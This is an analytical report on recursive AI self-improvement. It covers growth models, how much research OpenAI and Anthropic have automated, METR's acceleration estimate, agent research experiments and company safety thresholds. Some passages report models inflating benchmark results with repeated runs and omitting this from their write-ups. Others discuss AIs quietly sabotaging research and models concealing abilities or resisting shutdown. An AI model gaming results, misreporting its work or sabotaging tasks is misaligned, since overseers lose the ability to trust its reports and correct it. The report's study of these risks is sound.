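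They also rely on the assumption that research labour grows in proportion to A. This favours the case for acceleration, because a model that is twice as efficient to train does not necessarily do twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the link separately, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%. That implies a negative d for now, but they think the figure has been rising.

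The 9% comes partly from what AI engineers report about their own productivity, and people can be poor judges of that. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In a note published by METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They write that the most uncertain part is how much a more capable model raises the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the number that would have to reach 15%. They consider the possible bottlenecks, do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

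### The experts at CSET's workshop

Better data might not end the argument. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a private day-and-a-half meeting with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants agreed that the leading companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them publicly. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should start preparing for one. They wanted better information on how far automation had gone inside the companies.

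They disagreed about how likely an explosion was, often because they had different pictures of how research works. Some expected automation to make research 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive, with each obstacle overcome soon after it appeared. Others thought AI might take over more and more of the work and still run into diminishing returns, as in the slowing case above. A third possibility was that some tasks would be hard to automate and would slow down the rest. Finally, progress might be very fast but keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do, so that people remained central throughout. Toner and colleagues call this last picture the "expanding pie". The growth model captures it worst, because the model leaves out tasks that do not exist yet.

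Each camp could also explain away evidence for the other. In mid-2025 AI models were still bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Participants who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software that somebody would soon fix. The fast-progress camp sees the rising share of tasks that AI can do as the start of an explosion. The slow-progress camp thinks AI has been doing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that rapid progress on those only means it will sooner reach tasks it can't yet do. The growth of automation since the workshop fits both accounts, since agents have advanced fastest at building and running experiments and people have kept the decisions that are hardest to check.

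Participants also disagreed about how capable an AI that excelled at AI research would be in other fields. Some thought it would obviously be good at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this second possibility too, with a model in which AI research accelerates while the wider economy barely changes. Governments would then have some time to respond, but few outward signs that anything had happened.

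### Does principle 22 apply if no system rewrites itself?

Principle 22 covers AI systems designed to improve themselves in a way that "could lead to" rapid gains. The case for applying it to today's developers is that they say they are building AI that can do AI research, and the purpose of that research is to produce better AI, which will do the next round. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that companies are starting to pursue an idea that was abstract and futuristic until recently.

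Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks the picture of a single AI that improves itself is out of date. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he describes AI progress as the work of many specialised tools and the people who combine them. His example is automatic differentiation, software that calculates how to adjust each part of a neural network during training. Researchers used to derive those calculations by hand for every new type of network, and automating them let far more people work on deep learning. Tools like this save effort on thousands of tasks, and some of them are AI systems that the same research improves, so the whole arrangement improves recursively even though no part of it improves itself.

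If Drexler is right, a developer could argue that it has no system of the kind the principle describes. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also asks what the "self" is. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's original idea was a feedback process in technological development, which does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. Agents, people, automated tests and computers can form such a process together. A reading that covered only self-editing programs would put small academic experiments under strict controls and exempt a company with thousands of research agents, which the drafters can hardly have wanted.

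Drexler's account is more useful as advice about design. If improvement comes from many separate tools, people can inspect the work as it passes between them and decide what to combine. Drexler sees no practical need to build one opaque agent that does everything, because open and steerable arrangements would be equally valuable and less risky. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher that can deliver larger projects on its own seems to go against this advice, because AI would make many more of the decisions, even though the system would still use separate tools.

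### Does human direction take a system outside the principle?

A developer can also point out that people still direct the work, so fully autonomous RSI has not arrived. Applying strict safety measures to every product that helps improve its successor would be absurd, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit that works on security policy, distinguishes RSI from routine development by what happens after an improvement. Under the definition in IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a system must improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then use the improved version to make further improvements, so that the gains compound. An agent that fixes a bug in the training software would be doing routine development. If the model trained with that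 software were noticeably better at research, and the company used it to develop the next one, the process would start to look like RSI.

This is a sensible line, and it doesn't depend on whether a person remains somewhere in the loop. Unfortunately, it is hard to tell up close whether it has been crossed. IST expects RSI to arrive gradually, through many improvements in models and the tools around them. When it launched the initiative in August 2026, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute and with an initial grant of $875,000, IST (2026) acknowledged that there were no agreed signals for closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's director, Krystal Jackson, has since asked which configurations need stronger safeguards and how to recognise true RSI. The first question is probably more practical, because a company can describe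 how it has arranged its agents, their permissions and the people who approve their work long before anyone can show that its gains are compounding.

Human direction is a weak ground for exempting a system from Principle 22. The principle requires control measures, and having people approve each step is one. A developer that cited its supervisors to claim an exemption would be arguing that the principle does not apply because the developer is complying with it. The words "designed to" also refer to a system's purpose, and OpenAI has announced the purpose of its automated researcher, though it has not finished building the system.

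### What if the speed-up fades?

The best argument against applying the principle is that the loop may be too weak to matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that a growing role for AI in research does not demonstrate sustained improvement, and that a better component does not necessarily make the whole system better at research. The estimate of 9%, below the threshold of 15%, supports this. If d stays negative, automating a great deal of work will give developers only a temporary spurt.

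But the principle's wording is "could lead to", so a developer would need strong evidence that its system could not. The best available calculation puts the feedback at more than half the required strength, and rising, and does not rule out acceleration. Even if d were exactly zero, ten doublings would give a thousandfold improvement, which many people would call rapid. Uncertainty about d is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but it does little to show that the possibility is too remote for the principle to cover.

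Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, offers a different reason to expect less self-improvement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an improved AI would threaten the original in the same way that a superhuman AI would threaten people. He is replying to the usual argument about dangerous AI, that a capable AI would want to improve itself because more ability makes almost any goal easier to achieve. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips might build a more capable copy to help. If the copy gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same steel, and the original will lose.

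Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. An AI with only the first two would have good reason to stop improving itself. Salib thinks this order is likely, since roughly human-level intelligence is enough to see the danger and people have not yet solved alignment. An arms race might still push each AI to go ahead, but Salib cites game theory research suggesting that AIs could cooperate to avoid this more easily than people can. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

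The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar result with a formal model in an earlier paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), but he assumed that an AI could improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals. Salib considers that assumption highly debatable and makes an argument that does not depend on it.

The qualification that most weakens Salib's argument here is that AIs must have their way. In the research loop, a company decides to train a successor and tells its agents to help. An agent that speeds up some training code is carrying out a task, and nobody has asked whether it wants to be replaced. Salib accepts that people might build dangerous systems without any help from AI, and that an AI which solved alignment could improve itself without fear. OpenAI hopes its automated researcher will work on alignment, and success there would remove the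 reason for restraint that Salib describes. Progress also has not levelled off so far. Salvaggio reports a METR estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two. This suggests that companies are not waiting for their models to agree, though it doesn't refute the prediction, since today's models may not yet be the human-level agents Salib had in mind.

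But if Salib is right and a future model does have reasons to resist, it might refuse openly or quietly do the research badly. Developers would then have a system working against its instructions on the company's most important project, which is a strong argument for control measures. Salib does not claim otherwise, and says the paper's conclusion does not count against careful regulation.

The principle therefore hardly applies to a coding assistant that a company sells to customers and that its own engineers also use. It does fit a programme whose stated goal is an automated AI researcher, along with the models and agents dedicated to that programme. OpenAI's research intern is closer to the second case because OpenAI presents it as a step towards the automated researcher, although people still define its tasks.

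The CSET workshop gives developers a good reason to accept strict measures before they have proof that their gains are compounding. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it. By the time the evidence satisfied a sceptic, AI would be doing most of the research, and the people responsible for controlling it would understand less of that research than they do now.

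## How much AI research is automated so far

When CSET held its workshop in July 2025, outsiders had little evidence of how much AI research was automated. Toner and colleagues wrote that this information depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies. It still depends on the companies, but they now release much more. Since June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much of their research work AI does, and Anthropic has let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. Outside researchers have also given agents whole research projects to carry out alone. OpenAI's agents worked three times as many hours as its researchers, and Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but experts rejected the papers that agents produced on their own.

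### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents in agent-workdays. One agent-workday is eight hours of running time, summed over all agents, including those that other agents launched. In the post announcing its research intern, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, there had been fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

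eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, and points out that it does not amount to three extra days of research. A researcher who sets six agents to work for four hours each has used three agent-workdays, even if five of the six spend the time on an idea that fails. The error can also go the other way, since an agent may finish in an hour some coding that would take a person a day. Running time is a good measure of how heavily OpenAI uses its agents and a poor one of how much research they get done.

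OpenAI also published what its researchers' use of agents would cost at the prices it charges outside developers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, or about $150,000 over a working year, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. In January the median researcher had used agents only modestly. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The company presumably thinks this use is worth something, since it could otherwise sell the computing power or use it for experiments. But its researchers don't pay the bill, and they may use agents for jobs that nobody would have bothered with before.

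OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more informative. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so agents often couldn't finish even a day's work on their own. An intervention could be anything from a short correction to a rescue, so this doesn't mean that agents failed at half the work. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which probably include a lot of the more open-ended research.

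In January researchers mostly used agents to write code. By August they also used them heavily for technical help and for monitoring training runs, and one team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output, which OpenAI measures in tokens, the word fragments a model produces. This measure understates planning somewhat, because a decision to spend millions of dollars on a training run may fit in one paragraph. Still, the pattern is consistent with OpenAI's account that people set the priorities.

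The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had grown significantly too, so agents were not the only cause of the increase.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected a popular post that misreported this as a claim about 80% of the engineers.

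The share of code Claude writes is an imperfect measure of how much research is automated, because an engineer who tells Claude exactly what to write has still done the hard part, and a longer program is not necessarily better. Writing code may also stop being the bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the bottleneck at Anthropic is now human review of the code.

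In September Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise, and works in "collaboration" if it does large chunks of it under close human direction. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development and did about 90% in collaboration.

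These categories closely match levels 4 and 3 on Epoch AI's scale of automation. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the 90% must include the tasks that Claude led. Claude does a lot under a person's close direction in roughly 64% of the work, and does less in about 10%. None of the work is at level 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement.

Claude led none of this work in February, so the trend is more striking than the current level. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this projection in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and treats it as agreeing with other methods. The projection might be right, but six months is a short period to extrapolate from. A better model can move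 many similar tasks from "collaboration" to "leads" at about the same time, and the tasks that remain may be much harder. The percentage also depends on how Anthropic weights different tasks. For example, choosing the next big training run takes little of anyone's time but affects nearly everything else the company does.

Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. This is the least useful of its figures for judging progress, because an agent that reads one file counts the same as one that works all night. It is more useful for thinking about supervision, since people can't personally watch that many agents.

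### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of these figures could rise without AI research going any faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt so far to find out whether research has sped up. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

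METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The published calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

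METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then without AI it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for each estimate. These results are rough, because the 80% is itself a guess about Anthropic's current acceleration.

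| Basis of the estimate | Compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Compared with no AI help, if AI caused 80% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.7 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Lowest result from other analysis choices | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Highest result from other analysis choices | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The 1.4 figure is the best reason to doubt the headline figure. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the rise since then look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case other developers' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The first explanation would mean that the true acceleration is well below two.

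Including Anthropic's newest internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and an unchanged pace otherwise. The internal models make that harder to believe. Anthropic's own data also supported a higher estimate. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

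METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

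The assessment covers less than "AI research is twice as fast" suggests. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how well the scores predict performance on broader work. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in METR's tests of public models, whose AI research abilities are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

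### From a twelvefold speed-up to a doubling

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. This is hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress unless most of the productivity gain is lost before it reaches the finished model.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's overall ability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve two to three times as fast.

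Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates a factor of about ten, close to what the staff say.

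The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's square root corresponds to setting λ, the exponent on labour in the growth model, at 0.5. Labour would then have to increase about sixfold for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. The required increase would be less than fourfold with λ at 0.7, and about 21-fold with λ at 0.3. Cotra acknowledges that the factor of ten is very uncertain. The staff's figure is uncertain too. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

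Amdahl's law offers a simpler way to reconcile the two numbers. People who report a twelvefold gain may be thinking only of the tasks they give to AI. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI makes 55 days' worth of it twelve times faster. That part now takes about 4.6 days and the rest still takes 45, so the whole project takes just under 50 days, about half as long as before. The 55% is only an illustration, but the example shows how a researcher could truthfully report a twelvefold speed-up at a company that is moving twice as fast.

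The two explanations fit the same facts but lead to different forecasts. If AI cannot help with 45% of the work, even infinitely fast agents could make the project only 2.2 times as fast. Tripling the pace would require AI to speed up about 73% of the work twelvefold. On Cotra's account there is no such limit, and more AI labour keeps helping, though each increase helps less than the last. Which explanation is closer to the truth depends mostly on whether AI can learn to do the work that people still do.

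### Agents with a whole project to themselves

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests its title question directly through "shadow evaluations". The researchers gave an agent the central research question from a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

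They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate funds for experiments and full internet access.

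The agents handled the engineering very well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. People stepped in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

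The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early approaches, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, whereas a person with a weak paper and several hours left would probably have kept working.

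Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To guard against their own bias, they released the reviews and the logs they could make public, and repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but it also failed to run adequate experiments or contribute anything new.

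Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a numerically scored test in which a model tries to invent a training method as good as one that people recently published and the model has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. A generous assessment would give GPT-5.6 Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied earlier techniques.

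Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their agents, which tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The task may explain the difference, since luck can raise a numerical score much more easily than it can improve an expert's opinion of a paper.

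Owen and Bye's results also suggest that agents struggle with engineering as well as with coming up with good ideas. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Getting someone else's idea to work can take a lot of judgement about which experiment to run next and whether a bad result is due to the idea or the code.

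In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent also chose the question. It completed five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, which has a lower bar than a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviews were milder than the experts', so the five papers may be weaker than their ratings suggest.

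### Why one company can speed up while its agents fail alone

These experiments and METR's assessment test different arrangements of people and AI. At Anthropic, a researcher can notice within a day that an agent has abandoned a good idea too early and send it back to that idea, but the agents in the experiments had nobody to do that. A company can therefore double its pace with agents that would fail at a whole project on their own, as long as people supply the judgement and the agents do enough of the remaining work.

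The models also differ. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, while METR's data ran to October 2026 and included models that Anthropic had not released. Fable 5's poor result on InnovationEval may also be misleading, because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues cite this limit in explaining why they could not test the company's strongest model. Outsiders are probably testing weaker models than the ones the companies' own researchers use every day.

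Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may overstate or understate how far automation has gone in practice. High scores on tasks with clear answers may exaggerate how useful AI is in research, but a test in which agents must do everything alone will miss most of the help they give.

There is good evidence that well-specified tasks have been substantially automated. Agents write most of Anthropic's code, run experiments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and can handle the engineering of a research project for days at a time. They have likely sped up Anthropic's progress on such tasks, and a factor between 1.4 and 2 relative to the earlier period seems a fair reading of METR's results. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, but the company has not published a comparable estimate of how much faster its models are improving.

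There is less evidence on open-ended research, and it points the other way. Agents failed on all three human research problems that Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. gave them. Three problems are too few to show how often agents would fail in general, and both groups expect to test newer models. But the agents failed in similar ways, in some cases with plenty of time and money left, so a slightly larger budget probably would not have helped. No developer has published a case that clearly meets OpenAI's 2025 description of an automated researcher, a system that delivers larger research projects autonomously.

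How reassuring this is depends on how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If most progress comes from trying thousands of variations against a clear target, agents may already be good enough to do most of it. If it depends on a few people who can tell a promising failure from a hopeless one, those people will limit the pace of progress for some time. They will also have more to check, because agents produce more experiments and sometimes inflate the results, and reviewers are already the constraint at Anthropic.

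## The capability thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions when its models improve at twice the earlier pace, which is roughly how fast METR thinks they are improving now. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set their own thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Of the measures developers have adopted, these thresholds come closest to satisfying principle 22, because they tie particular precautions to progress towards self-improvement. Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had reached its threshold, but this obliged the company to do surprisingly little.

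### The parts of a threshold policy

A threshold policy has four parts. The company names a capability that would be dangerous without further precautions, such as the ability to replace its research staff. It chooses a way to measure how close its models are to that capability, usually by testing the models and asking employees what the models can do. It commits to a response, such as better protection against theft or a halt to training. Finally, it gives somebody the authority to decide that a model has reached the threshold. The parts depend on each other, since a promise to halt training is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached the threshold.

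Many of these policies deal largely with dangers from outsiders, such as a customer who uses a model to make a biological weapon. A company can reduce that danger by not releasing the model. But with automated research, the company itself is the main user. According to the notes on earlier versions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threat at its former research threshold was mostly AI sabotaging work inside the company, and generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model. A response that began only at public release would come too late to prevent this sabotage.

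### OpenAI's two levels and its research intern

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the revision dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, leaving High and Critical. The revision also added research categories for problems such as models that conceal their abilities or try to prevent a shutdown. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

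OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks instead of about twenty. A model would meet this second test very late, since OpenAI would already have built three new generations after three months at that pace.

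The High threshold requires strong security. The Critical threshold requires OpenAI to minimise the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release, and to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. The response required at Critical is, on paper, the strictest any of the three companies has adopted. But OpenAI reserved the right, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

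There appears to be no public record that OpenAI had rated any model High or Critical for self-improvement when it announced its research intern on 6 September 2026. This is odd, because the system can finish some tasks of several days and the whole research organisation uses it heavily, so it seems much like the assistant in the definition of High. OpenAI could reply that its agents still often need help to finish even a day's work, while a good mid-career engineer would not. OpenAI could have published this reasonable argument for a lower rating with the announcement.

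A High rating would have placed little extra burden on the company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, which requires the same standard of security. The main effect would have been that the public learned the next level up was the one at which OpenAI has promised to halt.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI should not certify itself. The system card for GPT-5.5, the document describing the model's abilities and tests, named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The critique also argues that OpenAI's framework gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from the narrower superhuman skills that models already have, and does not define the safeguards required at the Critical threshold.

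OpenAI has been more forthcoming about cybersecurity. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, experts disagreed about whether the model involved had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if it had not, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. OpenAI then announced that it had a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol for which "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Asking whether a capability can be ruled out is a better standard than waiting for proof of it, and OpenAI has no obvious reason not to apply the same standard to self-improvement.

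### Google DeepMind and the developers without a threshold

In the original version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, a model reached the first level for machine-learning research if it could significantly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It reached the second if it could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The February 2025 revision redefined the first level as AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast, and the second as the ability to do the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

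The framework recommends stronger protection against theft at each level, and internal governance bodies decide on the response. A further revision in September 2025 extended the review of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) to large-scale internal deployment of advanced research models. This was an important improvement because a company can automate its research without releasing anything. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing a threshold by late 2027.

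| Developer and version | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment, and outside review of risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Equivalent to a very good engineer assisting every researcher | Strong security |
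| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast for several months | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025, first level | Progress speeds up substantially, for example to double | Recommended security level |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025, second level | AI can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI | Higher recommended security level |

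Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither set a threshold for automating AI research, although Musk has since given an earlier date than anyone else for automating it fully. The leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, had published no comparable framework by August 2025.

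### How Anthropic rewrote its threshold

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own. One benchmark for autonomy was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. It also reduced the self-copying threshold to a "checkpoint" that called for more testing, because it no longer thought those abilities required stronger safeguards.

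In March 2025 Anthropic split its research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work at the company, and the upper level if it dramatically accelerated progress. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. At AI R&D-4, the company also had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced those risks.

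On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the existing policy. It dropped that entry-level threshold and kept only one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

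Anthropic was not trying to avoid writing reports, though the timing looks bad. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6. The more important change was that Anthropic dropped its general promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

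In April, version 3.1 clarified the new threshold. Readers had pointed out that it could mean either a doubling of progress in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the first. By the staff's informal estimates of their productivity, the company would have reached the threshold under the second meaning long before November.

Under the July version, 3.4, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also reached if the company should "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and looks likely to lead to further acceleration. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress improves models as much as training them with nine times the computing power would. Doubling the rate would fit two such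 years into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase in computing power.

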